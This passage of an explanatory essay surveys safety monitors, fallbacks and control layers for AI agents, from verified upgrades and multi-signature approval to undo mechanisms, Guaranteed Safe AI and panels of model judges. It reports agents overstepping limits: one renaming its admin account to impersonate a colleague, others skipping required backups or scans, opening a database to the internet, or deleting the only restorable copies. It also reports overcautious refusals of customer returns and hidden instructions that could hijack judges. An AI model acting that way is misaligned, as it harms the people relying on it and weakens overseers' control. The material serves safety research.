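A fixed specification also limits what an upgrade can do. Milawa's last checker is far faster than its first, but it can't prove anything that the first couldn't prove in principle. A safety core may need to go beyond its original specification, for example by adding a rule for a hazard that nobody had considered. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) points out that if the old criterion approves a new one, the new one is valid only by the old standard. If some other criterion approves it, the designers have to state what that criterion is. In either case, the guarantee is relative to a criterion that stays fixed while the system makes the decision.

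### A fixed specification for smart contracts

Ethereum programmers get round the ban on changing contracts by splitting each contract in two. One part, the proxy, holds the money and data and forwards requests to the other part, which contains the working code. The maintainers can point the proxy at new code. Antonino and colleagues object that this lets them install almost anything, as long as the right people approve. They propose a "trusted deployer" that works as follows:

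1. The creator supplies a specification along with the first version. For a withdrawal from the wallet, it requires that the wallet's total and the customer's balance both fall by the amount withdrawn, and that no other balance changes.
2. The deployer creates the contract only if a verification tool proves that the code meets the specification.
3. The specification never changes. The deployer checks each new version against it, and the proxy accepts new code only from the deployer.

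In a test on 50 versions of token contracts from 12 public projects, the verification found errors in 12 versions and couldn't reach a verdict on one more. The checks took seconds.

One of the 12 "errors" shows a drawback of a fixed specification. In a version of the Uniswap token, an account can give another account an allowance to spend on its behalf, and each payment normally reduces that allowance. If the allowance is the largest number the program can store, payments don't reduce it. This was probably deliberate, because programmers often use that number to mean unlimited permission. The deployer would still reject this version, and its developers would have to create a new contract with a different specification.

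The specification can also be too weak. The verification covers only what happens when a function finishes successfully, so a withdrawal function that always aborts would pass. A creator could install it as an upgrade and lock up every customer's money.

The deployer is an ordinary service outside the blockchain, because proving programs correct takes more computation than Ethereum allows. Antonino and colleagues assumed it was trustworthy and were working on running it in protected hardware. Anyone who gained control of its account could install unverified code. The deployer and its verification tool will also need upgrades, which the contracts' specifications don't cover.

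### Updates that need several signatures

Many organisations require several people to sign an update. Suppose any three of five keyholders can approve one, and a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each key. If the thefts are independent, the thief's chance of getting three or more keys is about 1 in 100,000. The keyholders can still approve updates after losing up to two keys, but not after losing three.

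A signature shows only that someone approved an update. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange whose wallet required several signatures. They had tampered with the web interface the signers used, so the signers approved a change to the wallet's code while thinking it was a routine transfer. Their separate keys gave little protection because all the signers relied on the same interface. It would be better to require both a proof that an update meets the specification and signatures from people who agree it should go ahead.

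Some agents use language models as reviewers. In *Ouroboros* (2026), several models review each change that a coding agent makes to itself, and the agent can't delete a protected set of principles. A broader review of the whole codebase runs only under one of the settings available to the owner. Approval from three models is probably worth less than it appears, because models often made the same mistakes in the N-version experiments. Ganesan's system normally requires a human to approve a new evaluator before it takes effect, but its autonomous mode doesn't.

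### Letting a system tighten its own rules

Requiring a person to approve every change is slow. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a system, Antahkarana, that can tighten its own rules but needs a human to loosen them. Each action the agent takes requires a single-use permission from a central control program. The agent can propose changes to that program's policy, such as the risk score at which the program notifies someone, but it has no way to express a change to the code that evaluates its proposals.

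A program determines whether a proposed rule is stricter or looser than the current rule, regardless of what the agent claims. A stricter rule takes effect automatically if it passes a series of tests. The agent must also predict how its proposal would affect recorded cases, and the system drops the proposal if the prediction is wrong. In a demonstration, the agent lowered the notification threshold from 0.80 to 0.59 so people would be notified of more of its actions.

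Soni checked a simplified model of the control logic by going through all 291 states it can reach. In every one, the agent acted only with a valid permission, never used a permission twice, and did nothing after a supervisor had stopped it. Soni also put a deliberate fault into each of three copies of the model, and the checking program found all three. Soni does not describe using this method to check the rule that only a human may loosen the policy.

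The test suite grew from 122 tests to 563 over six further releases. All the tests pass, and Soni reports that the original safety rules held throughout without changes. But Soni, the sole author, wrote the system, the model and the tests, and calls the results "self-graded" in the preprint. The model also leaves out the learned component that produces the risk scores. Because the core rules never changed, the six releases provide no evidence about how to upgrade a core safely. They show at most that a core can keep working when the system around it changes.

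### Is a stricter rule always safer?

Soni reasons that a system without supervision can then only become more cautious. That is correct for the monitor in a Simplex system, as long as the new rule does not apply to the fallback. If a stricter monitor refuses more commands, the fallback acts more often, and the induction still holds. In the water tank, a rule against ever opening the valve would prevent every overflow, but if the fallback also had to follow it, the tank would eventually run dry.

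Tightening the safety limit is riskier, because the old fallback may not be able to meet the new limit. Suppose the car must now stay at least 10 metres from the wall, instead of just not hitting it. A car 12 metres away and travelling at 10 m/s was safe under the old limit, because full braking stops it in 10 metres. But it would stop only 2 metres from the wall, so it can't avoid breaking the new limit. The engineers have to calculate a new safe set, and they can't switch to the new limit until the car is inside that set.

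A stricter rule can also block an action that somebody needs. Soni's tests include recorded cases where the system should not raise an alarm, so they should catch a rule that is too strict for ordinary situations. They are less likely to catch one that blocks a rare emergency action. An attacker could also exploit automatic tightening by staging near misses until the system blocks useful work, though the tests might reject some of the resulting rules.

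According to *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), no algorithm that always reaches a decision can reject every bad change and admit every good one. A gate that admits no bad changes will therefore reject some good ones, possibly including repairs to the gate itself.

In the extreme case, a stricter core can block any later replacement. Davis and Myreen remark that Milawa could safely install a checker that accepts no proofs, though it would be useless. Milawa would then never prove anything false, but it also couldn't accept a proof in favour of a better checker. Unless someone had already proved the claim needed to install another checker, this one couldn't be replaced from inside the system.

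## What can a general-purpose agent fall back to?

When a monitor blocks a command, the system has to do something else. A car can brake, but an AI agent that moves files, sends messages and runs programs for a company often has no response as simple or reliable.

A fallback has to meet three requirements:

- It is available from every state that the monitor permits.
- It finishes in time to prevent the harm.
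- Its result is acceptable, and stays acceptable until somebody takes over.

Full braking meets all three conditions while the car is in its safe set. It needs only working brakes and enough road, and engineers can calculate how long it takes. Once stopped, the car can usually stay where it is safely, though not in the middle of a motorway.

### Halfway through a database move

Suppose an agent is moving the records of an online shop's 100,000 customers from an old database to a new one. It copies the records in batches. As soon as it has copied a customer's records, the website switches that customer to the new database, and the agent emails them a new account number. After 60,000 customers, the monitor blocks a command from the agent that would delete data still in use.

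If the agent stops there, the two databases don't match. The old one has outdated records for 60,000 customers, so a warehouse that reads it could ship an order that a customer has cancelled in the new one. Letting the agent finish would mean trusting a program that has just tried to delete live data. Going back to the old database would lose the orders that exist only in the new one, and it would leave 60,000 people with account numbers that don't work, since nobody can recall the emails.

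The monitor blocked the harmful command, but the shop had already lost its fallback. Customers had begun using the new database before anyone had prepared a way to return to the old one.

### Stopping

Stopping is enough if the unfinished work affects nobody else. An agent that has only read documents or edited a private copy can stop at any time.

It isn't enough once the agent has changed something that other people use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and waited 81 turns for an answer, until the run ended with the account still under the wrong name.

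Carrying on after a failure can be worse than stopping. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, gave agents tasks with a required precaution, such as backing up a file before changing it or scanning a report before uploading it. When they made the tool for the precaution fail, the agent went ahead without it in 41 of 249 runs. When they injected faults at random, the agent did this in 9 of 247 runs. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still completed the task, so a check of the result alone would have missed the problem. Agents also skipped precautions in a third of the runs where nothing had failed.

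Ma and colleagues' remedy, ARGUS, attaches each precaution to an effect instead of a tool. Before any program uploads a file, that exact file must have been scanned successfully. The agent can propose a different way to finish the task. ARGUS first tries the proposal in isolation, then checks the conditions again just before each real step. For example, an agent may replace a broken backup tool with an ordinary copy command, but it must make the copy before it changes the file.

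In a test with four models, there were 97 violations in the 288 runs without ARGUS and none in the 576 runs with it. The design assumes that every route to a sensitive step goes through the check, and if that holds, no violations are expected. The effect on task completion is more informative. When the precaution tool failed, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks if ARGUS only blocked unsafe steps, and 21 of 33 if ARGUS also pointed out permitted alternatives. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35, and the other two models gained little.

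Permission can also expire while an agent is recovering. In 112 scripted cases where the permission behind a plan had since changed or lapsed, a version of ARGUS that rechecked permission before each operation rejected every operation, while a version that didn't recheck allowed them all.

If a step in a recovery plan fails, ARGUS's fallback is to stop and report what it has done so far. Its guarantees don't cover changes that must succeed or fail together on several systems, which is the shop's problem.

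### Asking a person

A person can deal with situations that nobody planned for, but asking one is a fallback only if the system can safely wait for the answer. If the shop receives an order every two seconds and an engineer takes 20 minutes to understand the problem, 600 more orders arrive while the databases are inconsistent.

People also have limited time, so the system must choose its questions. L3M, the agent software whose tokens limit what an agent can reach, bases this choice on how far it can undo an operation. Eisenach and colleagues distinguish four levels:

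| Undo level | What L3M can restore | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Nothing has changed | Reading a file |
| Reversible | The previous state | Editing one of the agent's files |
| Agent-reversible | The agent's own state, though others may have seen the change | Saving a version of its code |
| Irreversible | Nothing | Fetching a web page, or running a command line |

By default, L3M reviews a call only if it can't undo the call and no token limits the call's reach. It reviews every use of the command line, but not a request to a permitted website or an upload of code to a permitted store. L3M can't undo those either, but the person who set up the token has in effect approved them in advance. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could copy a secret key into a file and upload the file to a permitted store, where L3M has no further control over it.

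The reviewer is another language model. It reads the call and the agent's reason for it, and the agent can then keep the call, withdraw it or find another way. If the agent keeps a call that the reviewer rates as dangerous, they have another exchange. If they still disagree after that, a person decides.

In Eisenach and colleagues' tests, about 90% of the command-line calls ended with a verdict of safe. The agent switched to a tool that needs no review in about 6% of cases and withdrew the call in 2%. Only 2.4% of reviewed calls would have gone to a person. Each review took a median of 8.6 seconds. The software approved or rejected all the disputed calls automatically, so the tests didn't measure how well people would answer the questions. The reviewer can also be wrong, for instance if the agent's reason leaves out where a piece of data came from.

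### Restoring a saved state

Recovery blocks restore memory before trying another program, and L3M does the same for files. Before each edit, it saves the file's old contents in Git, a version-control program. Eisenach and colleagues prove that L3M can restore those contents exactly, assuming that Git returns what it saved. The copies last only until Git clears out old data.

Like a recovery block, L3M can't undo anything that has left the computer. *ACRFence* (2026) relates this limit to the long-standing "output commit problem" in computing.

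Restoring an agent to an earlier state can repeat an action it has already taken outside the system, such as a payment. A conventional program that retries a payment can send the same request with the same reference, so the bank recognises the duplicate. But an agent writes a new request, and if the reference or wording differs, the bank may pay twice.

A restored agent may also repeat its mistake. Wang and colleagues had Claude, a language model, trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Claude judged that returning to the point just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, it placed the error in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agents would have repeated it. In the other four, it found that the error had spread to shared data that a local restore doesn't reach. *AgentRewind* (2026) tries to prevent repetition by restoring the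 agent and its surroundings together while keeping a record of the earlier attempts.

The errors also entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through a run, and became visible after a median gap of another 67% of the run. At these figures, an error in a 100-step run enters at step 18 and shows up at step 85. If the system saves its state every ten steps, the seven latest copies all contain the error. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven, so a fallback that relied on them to act on such evidence would rarely have been triggered.

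Nobody reran the agents to test whether restoring would have worked, and none of the runs changed an outside system. For work such as the shop's move, restoring would probably help less often.

Restoring the database may also take too long. Copying back 500 gigabytes at 200 megabytes a second takes about 42 minutes, during which the shop either closes or accepts about 1,250 orders that the restored copy doesn't include.

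### Compensating actions

When an action has no exact reverse, another action can sometimes make up for it. A refund compensates for a payment, and a second email can correct the first. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas, which are long database jobs in which each step has a compensating step. If the job fails, the system runs the compensating steps for everything it has completed, in reverse order.

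The shop could copy the new orders back to the old database, restore the old account numbers and email an apology. Customers who had already given the new number to their bank might still use it for payments. A compensating step can also fail, for example if the old database rejects an order for a product that exists only in the new one. Engineers would have to test how to undo the move from every point where it might stop.

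The 2026 survey *Always-On Agents* considers compensation the most principled response to outside effects. It also recommends linking each effect to the records that justified it, so that if a record turns out to be wrong, somebody can find everything that needs correcting. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back.

An agent can also check whether it could undo an action before taking it. In Kang, Cho and colleagues' *POLAR* (2026), a person lists which tools reverse or compensate for which others, with the certainty and loss for each. Before each call that changes something, POLAR searches the list for a sequence that would undo the change. It scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the call if the score is below 0.80. A compensation with a certainty of 0.95 and a loss of 10% scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so POLAR would allow the call. With a loss of 20%, the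 score would be 0.76, and POLAR would block it.

POLAR never runs or tests these sequences, so they are only candidate fallbacks. L3M's developers, by contrast, must prove that some undo operation restores the earlier state before they can declare a kind of operation reversible. But the proof is about a model of the operation, so it applies to the real software only if the software matches the model.

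Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, using six models, most of them small. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. But one model lost 0.24 on the shop tasks, where POLAR often refused returns and exchanges, which customers are entitled to ask for.

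The undo sequences may not have caused the gains. In a separate airline test, a version that accepted only exact inverses gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The airline's list contained no exact inverses, so the restricted version refused almost every change. Weak agents may do better at airline tasks when they make fewer changes.

### Handing over to a simpler program

A Simplex system hands over to a simpler controller, and an agent could hand over to an ordinary program. The shop's engineers could write a script that moves the remaining customers or moves everybody back. A car's braking routine needs only the speed and the distance, but this script must account for which customers have moved, what format their data is in, and what has changed since. A general-purpose agent can leave the data in a state that the script's authors never considered, unless the monitor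 also restricts the agent to states that the script can handle.

Even physical systems don't always have such a program. In *SiLR*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generated 600 situations in a small simulated power grid. In 252 of them, a conventional controller that plans ahead with a model of the grid apparently couldn't clear every overload.

### Repairing a system that is already outside its limits

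SiLR is for systems that have already broken a limit and have no verified way to recover. The untrusted agent proposes repairs, and SiLR simulates each one, then uses a rule to decide whether to apply it. How well this works depends heavily on that rule.

The strictest rule admits an action only if that action ends every violation. If the repair takes several steps, this rule rejects the first step and the system stays broken. In 24 grid situations that each needed several steps, the rule led to recovery in 0 of 120 runs. A rule that total overload may not rise by more than 5% led to recovery in 96 of 120.

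But the total can fall even when one line's overload grows dangerously. Suppose two lines are each overloaded by 10 units, and an action changes the overloads to 19 and 0.1. The total falls from 20 to 19.1, although one overload has nearly doubled. SiLR therefore requires that no new line becomes overloaded and that no existing overload gets noticeably worse. With this rule, all 120 runs recovered.

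Zhou and colleagues prove that no other single score would solve the problem. Suppose line A is overloaded by 2 in one situation, and lines A and B are overloaded by 0.9 each in another. Moving from the first situation to the second creates a new overload on B, and moving back makes the overload on A worse. But any score must rate one situation at least as good as the other, so a rule based on the score allows at least one of these moves.

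They also tested the rules on 42,410 unsafe actions in situations with both overloaded lines and incorrect voltages:

| An action passes if it doesn't increase | Unsafe actions admitted |
|---|---|
| The total violation | 40.6% |
| The worst single violation | 41.6% |
| The number of violations, or the total if the number is equal | 53.6% |
| The set of places with a violation | 63.2% |
| That set, or the size of any violation (SiLR) | 0% |

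Zhou and colleagues assembled the actions for the test, so the percentages aren't rates to expect in practice. SiLR's rule also lets each violation grow by up to 5% per step, so an overload could grow by as much as 48% over the eight steps of a test run. The guarantee depends on the simulator matching the real system, and it limits only how much worse things can get. Recovery depends on the agent's proposals.

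The shop could use a similar rule by testing each repair on a copy of both databases and separately counting missing, duplicate and conflicting orders. The copy wouldn't show how 60,000 customers would react to a second email.

### Allowing only reversible steps

As L3M's tests showed, confining an agent to reversible or pre-limited steps has a price, which may be reasonable for some jobs.

However, a step can become irreversible after the agent has taken it. L3M's model of undoing an edit assumes the record still contains exactly what the agent wrote. If a customer has since changed their address in the same record, restoring the old contents would erase that change. Restoring a document also doesn't undo its disclosure to anyone who has read it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) therefore treats disclosure separately from restoring a file, and proposes a common way for tools to declare whether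 and how their effects can be undone.

The order of the steps often matters more than the steps themselves, because leaving the irreversible ones until the end gives people a chance to check them. The agent could copy all 100,000 customers into the new database while the website continues to use the old one. If anything goes wrong, the fallback is to discard the copy, which takes no time and affects no customer. Once the engineers have checked the copy, they can pause orders for a few minutes, transfer the latest changes, switch the website over and then send the emails.

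### Where a verified fallback exists

Sha's sorter, braking vehicles and the water tank all have a verified fallback. Under L3M's assumptions, so do edits to an agent's own files. An insulin pump has one in a more limited sense, since switching it off prevents an overdose, but the patient will need insulin again.

In each case, the monitor can measure everything the fallback depends on, and a model predicts what the fallback will do. The safety core also preserves whatever the fallback needs, such as the items on the list, enough road to stop or the saved contents of a file. The system can then stay in the resulting state, at least for a while, without further decisions, and engineers can state exactly what makes that state acceptable. This is much harder to state when the possible harm includes effects on other people.

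The untrusted component can be complex and still have a fallback. If a highly capable agent prepares the shop's new database, the shop has a fallback as long as the old database stays in use. But there is no fallback once a program starts sending the 60,000 emails, even if that program is simple.

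## Can safety rules cover consequences in the open world?

A fallback also needs a rule for when to use it. The rules for the car, the water tank and the spending limit all use quantities that a program can measure. People usually also want an AI agent not to help cause serious harm, and whether it does depends on what happens in the world after it acts.

### A distance rule and a harm rule

Suppose a drone must stay 30 metres from any other aircraft. It is flying at 10 m/s towards another drone, which may approach at up to 5 m/s, and it can brake at 5 m/s². In the worst case, the closing speed is 15 m/s, and the gap shrinks by 22.5 metres before the first drone stops it shrinking by flying backwards at 5 m/s. The monitor therefore has to intervene when the drones are 52.5 metres apart, plus a little more for the time between checks. The calculation uses only distances, speeds and a braking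 rate, all of which engineers can measure or set limits on.

Suppose an agent has written a tool that finds weak passwords by trying thousands of them on a login page, and the agent asks to publish it as a free software package. Security staff could use the tool to test their own systems, and thieves could use it to break into other people's. A monitor that enforces the rule "do not help cause serious harm" must either allow or block publication.

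The monitor would need a definition of harm. Suppose 2,000 companies use the package to fix weak passwords, and one thief uses it to break into a clinic. It isn't clear from the rule whether the benefits offset the damage, or whether the agent helped cause the break-in if the thief could have used a similar tool.

A definition wouldn't be enough without a model of how other people will respond. The monitor can inspect every line of the package, but inspection can't show how people will use it, because security staff and thieves can download the same file.

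The rule also has no time limit. The break-in may happen three years later, after another programmer has built the package into a product. Serious harm happens at a definite moment, so the rule is a safety property. But the monitor can prevent the harm only on the day of publication, because anyone may have a copy afterwards. A rule against harm within 30 days would need a shorter forecast, but it would not cover the harm to the clinic.

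### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose writing down the missing parts explicitly. Their approach has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, and how uncertain that description is.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

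The evidence can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The verifier can check the AI system's outputs, as the monitor does in a Simplex system, so nobody has to understand how the AI works internally.

One example is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification would require the machine to reject sequences that someone could use to produce pathogens or poisons, and to accept useful ones. The world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease.

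Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring at run time. If observations stop matching the world model, a trustworthy backup takes over, because switching off a car's controller on the road, for example, would be dangerous. They suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Neither measure would help much with the password tool, because the first sign that the model was wrong might be a break-in, and no backup could recall the copies.

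They acknowledge that the specification is difficult too, citing the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to find out what it believes. Engineers could use a measurable stand-in for harm, but this measure may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

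### Can anyone build the world model?

Critics doubt that safety rules can cover consequences in the open world, because a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only to the extent that the symbols describe it accurately. For example, engineers exhaustively checked the design of a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the check didn't cover the physical landing.

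Harm to people is much harder to model than a landing. In 2022, a leading simulation of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a very simple bacterium. Critics argue that predicting precisely what a new virus would do would require simulating a human body, with some 36 trillion cells, for years. A DNA machine could avoid the need for simulation by rejecting any sequence that resembles a known pathogen, but it might then let through an unfamiliar pathogen and block some vaccine research. With the password tool, it isn't even clear whose behaviour to simulate.

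Such a model is also hard to validate. Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests, pointing out that a self-driving car's million safe miles could be misleading because other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. But a world model fitted to the same miles could be wrong for the same reason.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a milder view, favouring a mix of approaches that includes formal verification but criticising many papers for substantially over-claiming.

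Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can take the model's unreliability into account. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then a system that is safe for n steps according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If the chance of an error is 0.1% per day, the chance of having no errors is 97% over 30 days and 48% over two years, so limiting the period helps. But someone has to justify the 0.1%, and it is hard to imagine what data could do that for the behaviour of strangers.

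They also suggest conservative models, which allow for a whole set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what each person will do. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds for all of them. This works for the drone, because the worst the other aircraft can do is approach at top speed. But people can commit crimes with a password tool or a text editor, so a verifier that allowed for everything people might do would block nearly every package.

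They also argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would be possible only in a world predictable enough to model. This argument seems weaker, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, while the verifier has to rule out every harmful one. A system can also cause harm by accident, without predicting anything.

Their most general reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. That is a good reason to write the model down, but the model could still be inaccurate.

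Supporters' replies to these objections are most convincing for bounded domains. They point out that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify rather than try to verify existing ones. Dalrymple and colleagues list some early targets, including computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and DNA synthesizers that can't make certain pathogens. A program can check the DNA rule by comparing a sequence with a list of pathogens. The critics' objections apply mainly to the broader requirement that nothing the synthesizer makes could harm anyone, and they still look right about that.

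### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Dalrymple was also the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its current director, Ammann, explains in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely.

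In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple describes how the programme had earlier dropped a plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work. General models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, so the programme moved the £18 million for that work to software tools for building mathematical models and proofs.

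The programme has since dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity its first priority. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA says it made the change because of the pace of AI progress and the poor prospects for a gatekeeper agreement, so the change isn't evidence that open-world models are impossible. But the programme will now probably do little to test them. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect internet connections in systems such as power grids. Engineers don't have to define harm to specify which messages a firewall lets through. There is also good evidence that such components work. Ammann cites an earlier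 American programme in which verified software, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a manned helicopter.

Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to physical systems and scientific models, and expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the specifications and assumptions will become the main things people have to trust. One possible specification limits how much an action may raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Suppose publishing the password tool raises the chance of a serious break-in somewhere from 3.0% to 3.1%. People could agree on whether that increase of 0.1 percentage points is acceptable, but both figures would have to come from a model of what people will do.

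### Limits that a program can check

Engineers can instead limit things that are easier to measure or estimate when the agent acts. None of these limits matches harm exactly, as the following examples for a company's software agent show:

| Limit | A harmful action it allows | A useful action it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions: publish only the company's own packages | Adding a security hole to one of those packages | Repairing another organisation's package |
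| Spending: at most £100 a day | Publishing the password tool, which costs nothing | Renting £400 of extra servers during an attack |
| Data flow: no customer data leaves the company | Publishing the password tool, which contains no customer data | Warning a bank that thieves have a customer's details |
| Rate: at most one release a day | One faulty release that a million computers install | A second release an hour later that repairs the first |
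| Side effects: change at most 10,000 computers | Disabling the 200 computers in a hospital | Closing a security hole on a million computers |

The password tool could stay within all five limits if the company publishes it as its own package and expects no more than 10,000 installations. Adding more would block more harmful actions, but also more useful ones.

The limits are still worth having because some of them put an exact cap on one kind of loss. An agent with a spending limit of £100 a day can't spend more than £36,500 in a year, however often engineers replace the agent.

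Limiting side effects is more complicated. Researchers often use a penalty for this, so that the agent's score is

R − λD

where R is the reward for the task, D measures how much the world differs from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose D is the number of computers whose software changes, and λ is 0.001. A repair that is worth 50 points and reaches a million computers has a penalty of 1,000, so the agent would do better to leave the security hole open. Disabling the hospital's 200 computers has a penalty of only 0.2. A penalty also doesn't rule anything out, because a large enough reward outweighs it.

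Engineers could give hospital computers more weight, but then they would be defining harm again. They also need a world model to estimate D, because nobody can count in advance how many computers will install a release.

Dalrymple and colleagues mention the more cautious option of requiring that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world at all. This requirement might suit a program that only answers questions, but an agent whose job is to publish software couldn't meet it.

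### Combining several layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Their example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms, bring water if someone needs it and leave people alone during rest periods. Its plan goes through three layers:

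1. The first layer checks the plan against the user's intentions, the rules and ethical limits before the robot observes its surroundings. It would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on.
2. The second layer checks whether engineers have certified the robot for its current surroundings. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit in a dim corridor. It can also limit which tools the robot may use and how long it may run before the next check.
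3. The third layer controls the robot's movements continuously, using methods such as control barrier functions.

Each layer's guarantee holds with a certain probability, provided the previous layer has worked. Suppose the first layer succeeds for 99% of plans, the second for 98% of those, and the third for 99.9% of the plans that the first two handled correctly. Multiplying these gives 96.9% for the whole system. If engineers know only each layer's overall success rate, they can subtract the three failure rates from 100%, which also gives 96.9% here. But if each layer succeeded 60% of the time, the subtraction would give a negative number and so guarantee nothing.

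Even 96.9% is low for a robot that works every day, because the risk accumulates over many plans. The probabilities are also much harder to estimate reliably than to multiply. Checking whether a plan fits what the user meant requires interpreting language, and Bensalem and colleagues expect to use learned models alongside formal rules for this. They have only sketched the design, and they list two relevant problems as unsolved: estimating the probabilities from runs that are not independent, and handling conditions that change after deployment.

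The design suits a robot because the second and third layers receive new information while they can still prevent harm. With the password tool, the most important information (who uses it and for what) arrives only after publication.

### Using AI models as judges

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) uses a panel of language models to judge changes to cloud computing systems. In its examples, two agents make dangerous changes that they have permission to make, which shows why permissions aren't enough. One agent has to fix a database's connection problem and opens the database to the whole internet. The other has to free up disk space and deletes a folder called "active" because it mistakes the contents for unfinished backups, when they are the only current copies from which the database could be restored.

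In He and Yu's system, an agent submits each proposed change with the observations it is based on. Judges from different model families review the change in different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. They can read the relevant data but can't change anything. Riskier changes need stronger support, and some roles have a veto. A separate program, the gate, carries out a change only after checking the judges' digital signatures.

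He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 scenarios. The rate of unsafe approvals was 18.5% with a single judge and 0.3% with the panel, which typically took 1.5 to 4 seconds to decide. These figures exclude the ambiguous scenarios, where judgement probably matters most.

A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of unsafe changes, and the correlation between their failures is ρ. The probability that both miss the same change is

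0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

If two judges each fail 10% of the time, the chance that both fail is 1% if their failures are uncorrelated, 5.5% if the correlation ρ is 0.5, and 10% if they always fail together. He and Yu estimate the correlation from evidence such as past decisions and deliberate attacks. For judges from the same model family, they assume a high correlation unless there is better evidence, which seems sensible given how often separately written programs share mistakes. But past records may not cover a new kind of attack. He and Yu warn that instructions hidden in a proposal could take control of a judge, and the same text might work on several judges.

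The signatures let the gate confirm that the required judges approved a change, but not that the judges were right. He and Yu say they aren't trying to prove that a change is absolutely safe. The 0.3% was measured on test scenarios, so it carries over to real use only if those scenarios resemble real proposals and people labelled them correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers from 0 to 10, with a standard set of tests at level 2 and strong guarantees beginning at level 8.

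With a learned judge, engineers also lose much of their freedom to replace the untrusted component. The car's monitor stays correct when engineers install a new controller, but a judge's error rate depends on the proposals it receives. A new agent might write more persuasive explanations, or propose changes of a kind that the judges handle badly. It might also submit more unsafe proposals. If errors are independent, a 0.3% chance of approving each unsafe proposal becomes a 26% chance of approving at least one in 100. Engineers would have to measure the panel's error rate again after any major change to the agent or any update to the judges.

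Exact limits can reduce the damage when the judges are wrong. If a company distributes updates from its own server, it can allow only 1,000 computers to install a new release on the first day. A fault that appears within a day would affect 1,000 computers instead of a million, even if every judge had missed it. The limit wouldn't contain a fault that takes a year to appear, because all million computers would have the release by then. It also wouldn't apply to the password tool once other people began sharing copies.
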